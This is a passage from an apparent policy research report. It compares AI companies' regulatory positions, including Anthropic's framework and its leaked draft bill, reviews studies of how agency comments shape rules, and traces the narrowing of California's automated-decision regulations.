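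Google's proposal moves towards central regulation, though less than it first appears to. Google still wants existing law to govern ordinary uses of AI, which was its main point in 2023, but it now treats the strongest models separately. It says recent advances in areas such as cybersecurity and biology make new safeguards necessary. This is a partial change of position, since FARO would carry out at least one check before release, although Google presents the proposal as continuous with its past views, writing that it had "long said" AI is "too important not to regulate".

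Google's descriptions of the audits are harder to reconcile. In the paper, FARO would ensure that companies engaged with annual audits before launching frontier models. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as "voluntary" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026). The two documents may be inconsistent, since they appeared in the same month and concern the same duty. Ambiguity is a likelier explanation, because the paper also says that developers "could" hire auditors. FARO might verify audits that companies choose to undergo, or it might require audits. A legislator would need to ask Google which it meant before treating the company as a supporter of compulsory audits.

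#### Microsoft

For Microsoft, Pielemeier and colleagues rely on a 2023 blueprint in which the company proposed a new regulatory body to license both the deployment of powerful models and the data centres that train them. Microsoft also wanted developers to notify the government before large training runs, and operators of critical infrastructure to have "safety brakes" to disengage a system that misbehaves.

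This matches Microsoft's 2023 letter to NTIA, at least on licences, but fits poorly with the company's 2025 letter to the White House, in which it preferred voluntary frameworks. Microsoft wrote the letters two years apart in response to very different questions, so it may have changed its mind or just emphasised something else. Searches turned up no explanation from the company. Anyone who treated the November comparison as current would record Microsoft as a supporter of licensing, based on a document more than three years old.

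#### Meta

Meta's public position is closer to the one in its letters. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg argued in an essay, *The Future Is for Everyone*, that delaying a model's release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. He proposed that companies instead share models with the government during training and provide technical staff to help examine them. He did not mention external audits.

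Meta had earlier supported preemption and refused to sign the EU's code, so it has been fairly consistent in resisting outside checks. Zuckerberg's proposal should still not be coded as opposition to all government testing. Officials who could examine a model during training might find a danger earlier than if they saw only the finished product, but on this account they would have no power to delay the release.

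### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic had supported mandatory testing in several dockets, but in 2025 its work on legislation focused on transparency. After SB 53 became law, Anthropic asked for a federal transparency standard to make the rules consistent across the country. In June 2026 it went further, with Amodei writing in *Policy on AI Exponential* (2026) that transparency laws were meant to produce evidence for better-targeted rules later, and that it was time for binding regulation because the risks were "clearly here".

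Anthropic (2026) published the details in a framework the same month. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish a risk report every six months and hire independent evaluators, who could publish their disagreements.

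On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarise the bill's terms, which can be compared with the framework.

| Subject | Public framework, June 2026 | Confidential draft, October 2026 |
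|---|---|---|
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting |
| Who can halt a model | Several options, including an agency acting directly or suing in court | A federal judge |
| Grounds for halting it | Options include a missing or poor evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people |
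| Evaluators | Independent, perhaps licensed, with public or pooled funding encouraged | Registered with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the results |

The draft is weaker than much of the framework on halting a model, but doesn't clearly contradict it. Anthropic had listed court enforcement among the possible safeguards against government overreach, and had said that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the thresholds came from California law. That explains the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds, but not the word "imminent". The framework, citing existing state law, defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", and a risk can be material long before it is imminent.

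Anthropic had publicly made its support for preemption conditional on a federal law that met or exceeded the strongest measures in its framework. The draft adopted several of the framework's weaker options but still overrode state laws. This case comes closest of those here to meeting the test, because the company and the obligation are the same and the documents are only four months apart.

#### Anthropic's explanations

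Anthropic described its draft bill differently as criticism grew. A spokesperson first told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". A few days later, Cimino said the bill translated those ideas into legal language for a small number of congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. His statement appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the company would revise the preemption clause "to better match the intentions" of the framework, and make clearer that states could regulate evaluators and a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a law that placed no limits on regulation.

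In December, Amodei also conceded that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He admitted that the preemption clause was too broad and that the team should not have presented the document as something like a complete bill, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). He denied that Anthropic had given up on stricter regulation.

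These explanations make deliberate deception less likely, but they don't remove the mismatch. Congressional offices could have treated the draft as the company's real position, whether or not its chief executive had read it. The original statement that the bill represented the framework is also hard to reconcile with the later admission that an important clause did not.

Critics focused more on the substance. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and that it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they already were. Mowshowitz thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards, because some failures of frontier AI could be irreversible. Cimino replied that the power to halt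 a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. Both concerns are serious, and the framework suggests one way to address them, by allowing emergency measures that lapse unless a court upholds them.

A more charitable reading is that a company may offer legislators a weak bill because it expects a strong one to fail, even though it would prefer the strong one. According to 凤凰网, Amodei described Anthropic's earlier work on SB 1047 and SB 53 in roughly these terms, as a pragmatic attempt to get the strictest rules that were politically achievable. Outsiders can't easily tell such a company from one that privately prefers the weaker rule. Without a leak, they could not even have asked the question here, just as TIME needed freedom of information requests to learn what OpenAI had told Brussels. The November comparison, published after the leak, still lists Anthropic as wanting an agency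 that can block a release, because it draws on the company's public statements.

Amodei has now promised that Anthropic would support internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, employee-like access for evaluators, waiting periods to slow AI self-improvement, and the power to delay or block dangerous models. He also said that federal law should serve mainly as a floor, leaving states free to pass stricter rules. That goes further than the June framework, in which Anthropic was willing to let a strong enough federal law replace state law on testing, evaluator licensing and related reporting. Readers can check Anthropic's future letters against these commitments.

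## How often comments change rules across US agencies

AI companies use staff time and pay legal fees to write comment letters, presumably because they expect some benefit. Researchers have tested for about three decades whether agencies change rules in response to comments. Most of their evidence comes from environmental regulation and other long-established areas, and they disagree about how much comments influence rules.

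### Why a changed rule doesn't prove influence

If a company asks an agency to extend a deadline from 30 days to 60 and the final rule allows 60, the company's comment may have persuaded the agency, or the agency may have reached the same view on its own. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) lists other things that can lead to revisions, including White House review, technical reconsideration inside the agency, statutory deadlines and the threat of litigation. Isolating the comment's effect would require an identical rule on which the company had not commented.

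Companies also choose what to ask for. Judge-Lord, in *Policy Influence*, found little evidence that public pressure campaigns directly make lobbying more successful, and suggests that groups may decide whether to run one partly by how well they expect to do. A company that asks only for what an agency already favours will appear successful without having influenced the agency. OpenAI and Google may have made some such requests in their 2025 letters to the White House. Conversely, a company that expects to bargain may demand the removal of a duty when it would happily accept half of it, and a researcher would then count a good compromise as a defeat.

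Companies can influence a rule before the agency proposes it. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue that agencies make many of their most important decisions well before publishing a proposed rule. In one study of EPA rules, industry had an average of 84 informal contacts with the agency per rule at that stage, while public interest groups had 0.7. A company that gets what it wants this early has little left to ask for, so its comment letter may simply welcome the proposal. The final rule then won't differ from the proposal, and comparing the two won't reveal the company's influence.

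The political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter, interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), found that agencies under pressure from interest groups strategically propose complicated rules and keep the rulemaking period short. So when a rule barely changes, the agency may have designed it to resist comments.

### Business influence

In 1998 the political scientist Marissa Martino Golden compared comments with the resulting rules for about ten regulations from three agencies. Businesses dominated the comments at two of the agencies, but she did not find that they had undue influence over the rules. Tran and colleagues describe this as the general finding of early research. With so few rules, Golden could read each one closely but could not exclude a moderate advantage for business.

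Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, used a larger sample of over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They coded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation than the agency had proposed, then checked whether the final rule moved in that direction. Rules tracked the wishes of business commenters but not those of other commenters, and businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

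The sample averages fewer than 60 comments per rule, so most of these rules were not famous controversies. A few well-argued business letters may count for most in that setting. But the objections above also apply to a match in direction. If businesses tend to ask for relief when they can see that an agency is wavering, the same pattern would appear without any persuasion.

A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, describes evidence that looks stronger, from the study that counted informal contacts. In that study, industry filed 81% of the comments on the EPA rules and public interest groups filed 4%. The study also found that 83% of the changes between the proposed and final rules weakened them. The researchers inferred that industry comments influenced the EPA more than comments from public interest groups did.

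The inference is reasonable, but the legal procedure would produce some of this imbalance by itself, because agencies can reduce duties more easily than they can add them. Even an agency that listened equally to everyone would probably make more weakening changes than strengthening ones. EPA also changed about 70% of these rules after they became final, typically because someone had petitioned the agency or a court. Public interest groups took part at that stage almost as much as industry did.

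The kind of request seems to matter as well. In the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, Stuart Shapiro found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with a large economic impact. Commenters who only wanted clearer language succeeded more than half the time, while those who wanted a different policy succeeded significantly less often. Counting every change equally will therefore make agencies look more accommodating than they are.

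### Mass campaigns

Advocacy groups often ask their supporters to send an agency the same letter. Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in the flood?*, studied 1,049 such campaigns in 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. They examined whether EPA mentioned a comment in its published responses and whether the final rule changed in the way the commenter had requested. EPA did mention the campaigns, but less often than other comments. Its final rules generally did not match the changes commenters requested, especially those requested by campaigns.

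The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*, an account of an earlier version of the study, explains the second measure. The researchers compared requested changes with actual changes on five dimensions: who the rule covered, which substances it covered, the outcomes it required, its dates, and its monitoring and reporting standards. Requests agreed with the actual changes 42% of the time for letters from companies and organisations, and 26% for mass comment campaigns.

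The gap doesn't necessarily mean that EPA favoured organisations. Campaigns mostly demanded stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter duties or later deadlines, which are easier to grant within the same docket. Campaign letters also averaged only 223 words. Balla and colleagues think the law explains much of the pattern, because an agency has to address relevant arguments and most form letters contain few.

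### Cited but not followed

Agencies often respond to comments without changing the rule. In *Hearing, not heeding* (2026), Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of citations to comments came without a change in the binding text. According to Tran and colleagues, Love found that agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, and argued that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their discretion over policy.

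This fits agencies' legal incentives. A wealthy trade association is more likely to sue, so an agency has good reason to answer its letter at length even if it doesn't act on it. Shapiro similarly found that agencies answered objections to a rule's legal basis in much more detail than other comments but rarely changed policy because of them. Measuring influence by counting citations would therefore rank these commenters too highly.

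The remaining third of citations can't all count as successes for commenters, because agencies might have made some of those changes anyway. Love's measure also leaves out changes to an agency's explanation of a rule, which can matter to companies when the rule's text is ambiguous.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more positive conclusion from a much larger collection, 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. The researchers used AI models to split rules into provisions and comments into claims, and then match the two. They call agencies "broadly responsive". Yet in their data, agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to and partly agreed with another 11%, a total close to Love's one-third. Agencies disagreed with 35%, and only acknowledged most of the rest or gave an unclear answer.

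They also looked for commenters' wording in the final rules. Agencies directly adopted wording from 10.8% of comments matched to provisions they modified and 26% of comments matched to provisions they added. Human readers checked a sample and confirmed 80% of the cases that the model had labelled as direct borrowing. Both borrowing rates exclude comments on provisions that the agency left alone or deleted, so the rate for all comments must be lower. Borrowed wording is stronger evidence of influence than a rule that only moves in the direction a commenter wanted, although a commenter and an agency can use the same words because both took them from a statute.

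Spangher and colleagues also say that their data confirm Wagner's theory of information capture, because 63% of industry's claims concern economic costs and 67% of law firms' claims concern legal questions. These percentages show what those groups write about, but not that they overwhelmed anyone or got the rules they wanted.

### An audit of 12,243 obligations

Fan and Yao's method is the closest to one that would suit company letters, because it tracks individual obligations. They chose 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, some at random and some because they had attracted a lot of attention. Together these had 70,075 usable comments. Software picked out sentences containing words such as "must" and "may not", and an AI model checked the results. The model then matched comments to the obligations they addressed and labelled their stance. A program scored how similar each proposed obligation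 was to its closest match in the final rule, and classified it as unchanged, edited, modified or dropped. Fan and Yao counted every category except "unchanged" as revised.

Seven rulemakings contained no usable obligations, which left 29 rulemakings with 12,243 obligations. Commenters addressed only 684 of these, and five or more commenters addressed 168. EPA revised 69.0% of those 168, compared with 51.5% of the rest, a gap far too large to plausibly be due to chance.

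Within a single rulemaking, however, the evidence for the link was inconclusive. A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Rules A and B each have 100 obligations. Rule A is contentious, and a court decision has forced the agency to rewrite most of it, while Rule B is routine.

| | Revised, five or more commenters | Revised, fewer commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 32 of 40 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
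| Rule B | 4 of 10 (40%) | 36 of 90 (40%) |
| Both rules together | 36 of 50 (72%) | 84 of 150 (56%) |

Comments did not make an obligation more likely to change in either rule. Heavily commented obligations still changed 16 percentage points more often across the two rules combined, because most of them were in Rule A, where the agency was rewriting nearly everything.

EPA's real rulemakings don't follow the example exactly. When Fan and Yao compared obligations only with others in the same rulemaking, they found an odds ratio of 1.54 for revision of heavily commented obligations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. The odds of revision are the chance that an obligation changes divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio of 1 would mean that heavy comment made no difference. If an ordinary obligation had a 51.5% chance of revision, a heavily commented one would have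 about a 62% chance, with a confidence interval from 47% to 75%. The sample is too small to tell whether comments had a substantial effect within each rulemaking or none.

#### Revisions that nobody asked for

EPA revised roughly 6,300 obligations. Even if it had revised all 684 that drew a comment, they would make up only about 11% of the total. Fan and Yao conclude that comments can't be the main reason for revisions. Commenters had also addressed only three of the 210 obligations that EPA dropped, which supports their conclusion.

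The conclusion is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. More than half of all EPA comments consist only of an attachment, and Fan and Yao recovered text from just 1,634 attachments. They could analyse only about a third of the comments in the rulemakings they chose. Companies and trade associations often file PDFs, so some obligations that seem to have drawn no comment may have been discussed at length in unprocessed files. One successful comment can also change many obligations, for example by persuading the agency to alter a definition. A comment that disputes the science behind a whole rule may not match any single obligation.

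The link between comments and revisions also varied over time. Heavily commented obligations changed 35 percentage points more often than others in rules proposed from 2010 to 2012, but 18 points less often in rules proposed from 2019 to 2022. The later groups contain only four or five rulemakings each, so one unusual rule could have produced the reversal.

#### Support and opposition

Fan and Yao found no sign that EPA followed the balance of opinion by revising the obligations people opposed and keeping the ones they supported. EPA revised 62.3% of the 212 obligations with at least one opposing commenter and 68.3% of the 312 with at least one supporter. If we treat the two groups as separate, the data are compatible with EPA revising opposed obligations anywhere from 14 percentage points less often to about 2 points more often than supported ones, so it is unlikely that EPA revised opposed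 obligations much more often.

But the groups overlap, because one obligation can attract both supporters and opponents. "Revised" also covers changes in any direction, so a limit that companies opposed would count as revised whether EPA tightened or loosened it. The result therefore shows that opposition did not make change more likely overall, but not whether EPA's changes favored the opponents.

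#### Organisations and editorial changes

Fan and Yao's third finding concerns the heavily commented obligations that EPA revised. They asked whether organisations had written most of the comments on each, and whether EPA had changed the substance or only the wording. On the second question, their software barely agreed with human readers (a kappa of 0.14), so they classified the obligations by hand, asking whether a regulated company would have to behave differently under the final version.

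| Kind of revision | Mostly organisations | Mostly individuals or evenly split | Share mostly organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial | 13 | 2 | 87% |
| Substantive | 57 | 43 | 57% |

They describe organisations' comments as concentrated in editorial changes, which is true only relative to individuals' comments. Of the 70 obligations that drew comments mainly from organisations, 57 changed in substance, so it would be a mistake to conclude that organisations mostly won trivial edits. The difference between organisations and individuals is also fragile because it rests on 15 editorial changes, and it was again inconclusive within individual rulemakings.

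The labels for commenters are even weaker. The government removes organisations' names from the bulk data, so Fan and Yao had to guess from each comment's title whether it came from an individual or an organisation. They labelled a comment as an individual's if its title contained "submitted by", "on behalf of" or "written by", and as an organisation's otherwise. A law firm writing "on behalf of" a chemical company would therefore count as an individual, and an anonymous citizen could count as an organisation. With a stricter method, organisations were the majority on only 4 of 111 heavily commented obligations, too few for any comparison. Fan and Yao had not checked either method against human judgement, and they present the finding as conditional on the labels.

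They argue from this that inequality arises mainly before the agency responds, because some have more resources than others to find and contest particular obligations. That is plausible, but their within-rule estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the agency also shows favouritism when it responds.

### How much do rules change at all?

Researchers also disagree about how much of a proposed rule reaches the final one. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey (2026) compared the grammar of obligations in proposed and final rules, while Fan and Yao measured similarity in meaning.

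| Study | Rules compared | Proposed obligations still recognisable in the final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leahey | 954 pairs from many agencies, 2016–2026 | 32% |
| Spangher and colleagues | 6,954 dockets from 44 agencies, 2016–2026 | 57% |
| Fan and Yao | 29 EPA rulemakings, 2010–2022 | About 98% |

The samples differ, but the methods probably account for much of the gap. Leahey acknowledges that his method counts an obligation as removed if the agency completely rewrites the sentence but keeps its meaning. Fan and Yao's looser test could match two obligations that merely concern the same subject. Leahey concludes that rulemaking works as a filter, in which agencies remove proposed obligations six times as often as they modify them. Fan and Yao's figures suggest that EPA instead rewrites obligations and hardly ever removes one. A company that asked an agency to remove an obligation might therefore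 appear to have succeeded in one dataset and failed in the other.

Leahey found that only about 0.6% of surviving obligations changed between "must" and "may". Companies that ask an agency to make a binding duty voluntary are evidently asking for a rare change.

### How far this applies to AI rules

The result on mass campaigns probably applies best to AI rules, because it follows from law that covers every agency. It is also consistent with what happened to the copyright complaints in the AI Action Plan docket, although the government had no duty to answer those. Love's finding should also hold for any proposed AI rule that companies might challenge in court. If so, a long, respectful reply to a frontier developer would be poor evidence that the agency had accepted the developer's argument.

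Numerical rates are much less likely to carry over to AI rules, because they vary greatly between agencies. In Leahey's sample, 57% of proposed obligations survived in Treasury rules but only 19% in Interior Department rules. EPA has regulated many of the same industries for decades, under detailed statutes and with frequent lawsuits from both sides. BIS had never run a reporting system for AI developers, and it was relying on a law about defence supplies. Agencies may also issue some AI rules without public comment, under the exemption for military and foreign affairs. Rates could differ again for state rules. A study described by the Cato Institute found that New Jersey agencies rarely made substantive changes in response to comments.

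Studies that compare proposed rules with final rules also have to leave out proposals that never became final, such as the BIS rule. They therefore miss cases in which a change of president mattered more than the comment letters.

AI companies may have more influence than the averages suggest. They know things about their own systems that an agency can't easily learn elsewhere, and there are few of them, so each can expect a meeting. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski write that agencies generally need outside information most, and are most open to alternatives, in the early stages of rulemaking. Most AI dockets are requests for information (RFIs), which come at that point. A company's answer to an RFI could therefore shape a later rule more than a comment on the finished draft would, but no one could measure the change because there would be no earlier text to compare the rule with.

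Researchers won't soon be able to establish statistically whether comments change AI rules. Fan and Yao had about 420 obligations per rulemaking and could not get a clear answer when comparing obligations within the same rulemaking, and an AI rule may contain only a few dozen. At least seven of the letters to BIS took a position on quarterly reporting, so that duty would have counted as heavily commented. But the 69% figure would have been a poor forecast of whether BIS would revise the duty, because the figure partly reflects how much EPA was rewriting the surrounding rules. For a single AI rule, researchers will learn more from reading successive drafts alongside the agency's stated reasons for each change.

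## AI rules before and after comment

California's privacy regulator published successive drafts of its rules on automated decisions and explained most of the changes between them. This record offers an unusually good chance to trace a business group's request into binding rules. The rules, adopted in July 2025, mainly cover businesses that use software to make decisions about people, such as employers and lenders, but one change mattered to companies that train AI models.

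### How California's definition shrank

Proposition 24, a privacy law that California voters approved in 2020, created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). It required the agency to write rules letting consumers opt out of "automated decisionmaking technology" and find out how businesses use it. The law did not define the term, so the agency's definition would largely determine which businesses had to comply.

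The agency narrowed it twice. National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* describes the first change, which came before the formal proposal. CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains the second.

| Version | Technology covered |
|---|---|
| 2023 draft | Facilitates human decisions "in whole or in part" |
| Formal proposal, November 2024 | Replaces human decisions or substantially facilitates them, for example as a "key factor" |
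| Revised text, May 2025, and final rule | Replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, meaning that a business uses the output without human involvement |

Suppose an employer's software scores 200 job applicants, and a recruiter reads every application alongside its score before deciding whom to interview. The 2023 draft would have covered the software, and the 2024 proposal would have covered it if the score was a key factor. The final rule doesn't cover it, as long as the recruiter knows how to interpret the score, considers other relevant information and has the authority to disagree. But if the software rejects 150 applicants and the recruiter sees only the other 50, the rule probably protects the 150.

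A business covered by the rule must tell people before it uses the technology on them, usually let them opt out, and explain on request how it reached a decision. Applicants in the first version of the example lose all three protections because a person reviewed their applications, even if that person nearly always followed the score.

*CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2025) reports that staff offered three alternative definitions at a board meeting on 4 April 2025. One was broader than the proposal and would have included software that only assists people. Another covered software that "substantially replaces" human decisions, and the narrowest covered only significant decisions made with no human oversight. The board mainly discussed the first two. The final rule uses the words "substantially replace" but defines them as making a decision without human involvement.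 This brings it close to the narrowest option, so comparing only the key phrases would miss part of the change.

### What business had asked for

In a February 2025 letter, the California Chamber of Commerce supported the stated goal of protecting privacy while advancing innovation, but argued that the agency had turned a privacy law into "broad AI regulation" (CalChamber, 2025). The table compares six of the letter's requests with the final rule.

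| Request | Result | Did the agency credit comments? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit opt-outs to significant decisions made without human involvement | Adopted | Yes |
| Delete every reference to artificial intelligence | Adopted | No |
| Drop the duties on behavioural advertising | Adopted | Partly |
| Drop the duties on training decision-making technology | Removed from the notice and opt-out rules, narrowed in the rules on risk assessments | Yes, for part of the change |
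| Remove disclosures that consumers have not requested | Rejected, though the agency added an exception for trade secrets | – |
| Limit opt-outs to rights already in the law, mainly those on sensitive information | Rejected | – |

The agency said it changed the definition in response to comments asking it to follow other jurisdictions more closely. That is much better evidence than the matches in the federal RFIs, because it includes an earlier text, a specific request, a change in the requested direction and an acknowledgement from the agency. But the acknowledgement does not identify whose comment mattered. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking* also asked the agency to clarify "substantially facilitate" and focus on the highest-risk uses.

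The limit to decisions without human involvement was a much more valuable success than the deletion of the references to AI, because the limit can take a whole product out of the notice, opt-out and access rules. The agency maintained that the rules still cover personal information processed by AI, even without those references.

For AI developers, the most important change may be to risk assessments. The proposal would have required a business to assess the privacy risks of using personal information to train certain AI systems, including ones capable of operating generative models or producing deepfakes. The final rule drops that language and requires an assessment only if the business intends to use the information to train technology for certain purposes, such as making significant decisions. The agency said it added the intent requirement in response to comments. The only reason it gave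 for removing generative models was to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time".

### Changes without a credited request

The agency uses that phrase, or something close to it, throughout its explanations. It gave this as the main reason for removing insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list of significant decisions. IAPP's *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules* reports that the board had directed staff in April to remove some categories. The list still includes lending, housing, education, employment and health care.

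The agency also deleted a duty to check whether technology worked as intended and did not discriminate when it identified or profiled people by their physical or biological characteristics. It again said it wanted to simplify compliance, and it credited no comments. The Chamber had complained about compulsory self-testing, so a researcher who looks only for matching requests would count the deletion as a success for the Chamber, but one who counts only changes credited to comments would not.

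Some changes helped consumers. The agency now requires a business to explain how it will make a decision about someone who opts out, and it credited commenters with suggesting this. Partly because of comments, it also added a list of sensitive locations, such as healthcare facilities and places of worship. But the list replaced a broader duty to assess the profiling of people in publicly accessible places, so the change narrowed the rule overall.

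The agency also reduced businesses' paperwork. Businesses still have to do risk assessments, but they no longer have to send the agency shortened versions of all of them each year. Instead, they submit the number of assessments, the categories of information involved and a sworn statement, so the agency will see much less of the assessments unless it asks. If it asks for a full report, businesses have 30 calendar days to provide it, up from ten business days. The agency credited comments for both changes.

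#### A misleading measure of success

The agency estimated that its revisions cut businesses' direct costs over ten years from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The rules cover more than AI, so this saving does not measure the value of the concessions on AI alone. Annual cybersecurity audits, which the same rules require, account for 71% of the remaining cost, and the duties on automated decisions account for only 9%.

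Part of the fall in estimated cost is also a correction. The agency decided that existing law already required all businesses to follow a cybersecurity framework, so it stopped counting some audit work as a new cost. It also reduced the work an audit requires. Removing behavioural advertising lowered the estimated number of firms that needed risk assessments by only 2%. Researchers should therefore check the cost of each duty before treating a lower total as a win for a particular commenter.

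### The second round of comments

The agency published its revised text on 9 May 2025 and accepted comments until 2 June. Business groups were fairly pleased. Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft* (2025) quotes a lobbyist for the California African-American Chamber of Commerce calling the changes a "step in the right direction". Consumer Reports (2025) asked the agency to restore testing of physical and biological profiling and the right to opt out of behavioural advertising, among other protections.

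The agency made no further substantive changes. It rejected requests both to narrow the definition further and to broaden it again, according to CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B* (2025), a 141-page table of replies. Business had already won most of what it could on the definition in the first round, so an equal number of rejections in the second round alone would be poor evidence of even-handedness.

The timing probably mattered too, because later requests would have been harder for the agency to grant. It had until November to finish, according to KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*, and another substantive revision would have meant another comment period.

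One small change shows how easily a coder could misread the replies. Several commenters worried that the phrase "includes profiling" would bring ordinary analytics under the rule. One suggested limiting the phrase to profiling that "replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking". The agency began its reply by disagreeing, but ended by saying that it had "nevertheless" added almost exactly those words. It treated the addition as a clarification because it thought the rule already meant that. A model that sorts replies into agreement and disagreement, as in the study by Spangher and colleagues, could easily have recorded this reply as a rejection.

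#### Can businesses define themselves out of the rule?

Critics mainly objected that an employer could avoid the rule by claiming that a person makes the final decision. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) had raised this in February with evidence from New York City, which requires notices and bias audits for some hiring software. Employers there have similar discretion to decide whether the law covers their software. Researchers looked at 391 of them and found notices for 3% and audits for 5%.

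Those figures may overstate the problem, because some of the 391 employers may not have used such software. But outsiders can't tell which ones, and that is a serious weakness in a rule that depends on disclosure.

The agency replied that a business can't avoid the rule just by certifying that it isn't covered, because it would be breaking the law if it used the technology as the rule describes and didn't comply. It also pointed out that a human reviewer must analyse the output. Some commenters wanted the rule to say that reviewers need enough time and resources, since people tend to trust automated recommendations too much. The agency considered this unnecessary because analysis already takes time. Its reading of the rule is reasonable, but an explicit requirement would have been easier to enforce against an employer that gave its recruiters 20 seconds per application.

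### Comments or political pressure?

On 19 February, 18 state legislators submitted a comment on official letterhead that criticised the regulations and asked the agency to redo them. The lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed that the California Chamber had drafted it, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). The Chamber, which submitted its own letter as well, declined to say whether it had been involved. A coalition representing companies including Meta also urged lawmakers to press the agency.

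The Chamber and the legislators did not make their similar complaints independently, but a researcher who coded the docket by author would record them as independent. The legislators could still influence the agency in ways the Chamber couldn't, since they can change its powers, so their letter was both a comment and a form of political pressure.

Governor Newsom also wrote to the board on 23 April, according to Fisher Phillips' *Battle Over California's Proposed AI Rules*. He warned that the rules could have "significant unintended consequences" and impose substantial costs. Staff had already proposed a different definition and the removal of behavioural advertising at the April board meeting, before he sent the letter, so it can't have prompted those changes. But in the letter, which KQED obtained, Newsom wrote that his office had been giving agency staff the same message "over the last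 year".

EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, said the draft had become significantly weaker between the April and May meetings and blamed the technology industry, state lawmakers and the governor. The agency wrote in its replies to the second round of comments that the requirements "align with efforts by Governor Newsom and the Legislature". It did not say it had changed the rules because of the governor or lawmakers, but it would have had little reason to mention them if it were indifferent to their views.

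Opposition also came from inside the agency. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who helped draft Proposition 24, said before the formal comment period opened that automated decision-making was "just a tool" and did not inherently affect privacy. The Chamber quoted him in its letter. KQED reported that he also feared lawsuits that would overwhelm the agency's small staff with paperwork. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* begins its account of the retreat with his doubts, followed by industry opposition and the letters from politicians.

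The comments probably did more to shape the changes than to make the agency retreat. They gave the agency legal arguments, examples from other jurisdictions and specific wording. Pressure from the governor, legislators and a sceptical board member made it hard to keep the original scope. The effects of the comments and the political pressure are hard to separate, because the Chamber was behind at least one of the political letters and had campaigned for others. CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency's Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation* urged supporters to write to the board, the legislature and the governor's office. Consumer groups had no comparable political support, so the agency's decision doesn't show that business had the better arguments.

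The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the regulations in September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions. The agency granted the extra time in response to comments and reserved the right to revisit its definitions.

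### Three federal cases

Changes of government are easier to identify in federal rules because a new president can appoint new agency heads and set a different regulatory policy.

#### Predictive software in medical records

In April 2023 the US health department proposed a rule known as HTI-1. Part of it covered predictive tools in certified medical-records software, such as a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The department wanted hospitals and doctors to be able to see what data a tool was trained on, what it was for and how its developer had tested it for accuracy and fairness.

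The proposal covered tools that connected to a records system, even if another company had made them. Records companies objected that they could not vouch for products they did not control. The department's final rule, released in December 2023, made a records company responsible for disclosing this information only for tools it supplied as part of its own product. The same administration wrote both versions, so a change of government can't explain the narrowing. The companies' objection is a plausible reason for it.

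Under the narrower duty, a hospital that bought a model separately would have to get the information from that model's developer, which might not be subject to the rule. But a records company might have been unable to provide reliable information about someone else's model, so the original duty might have produced little useful disclosure anyway.

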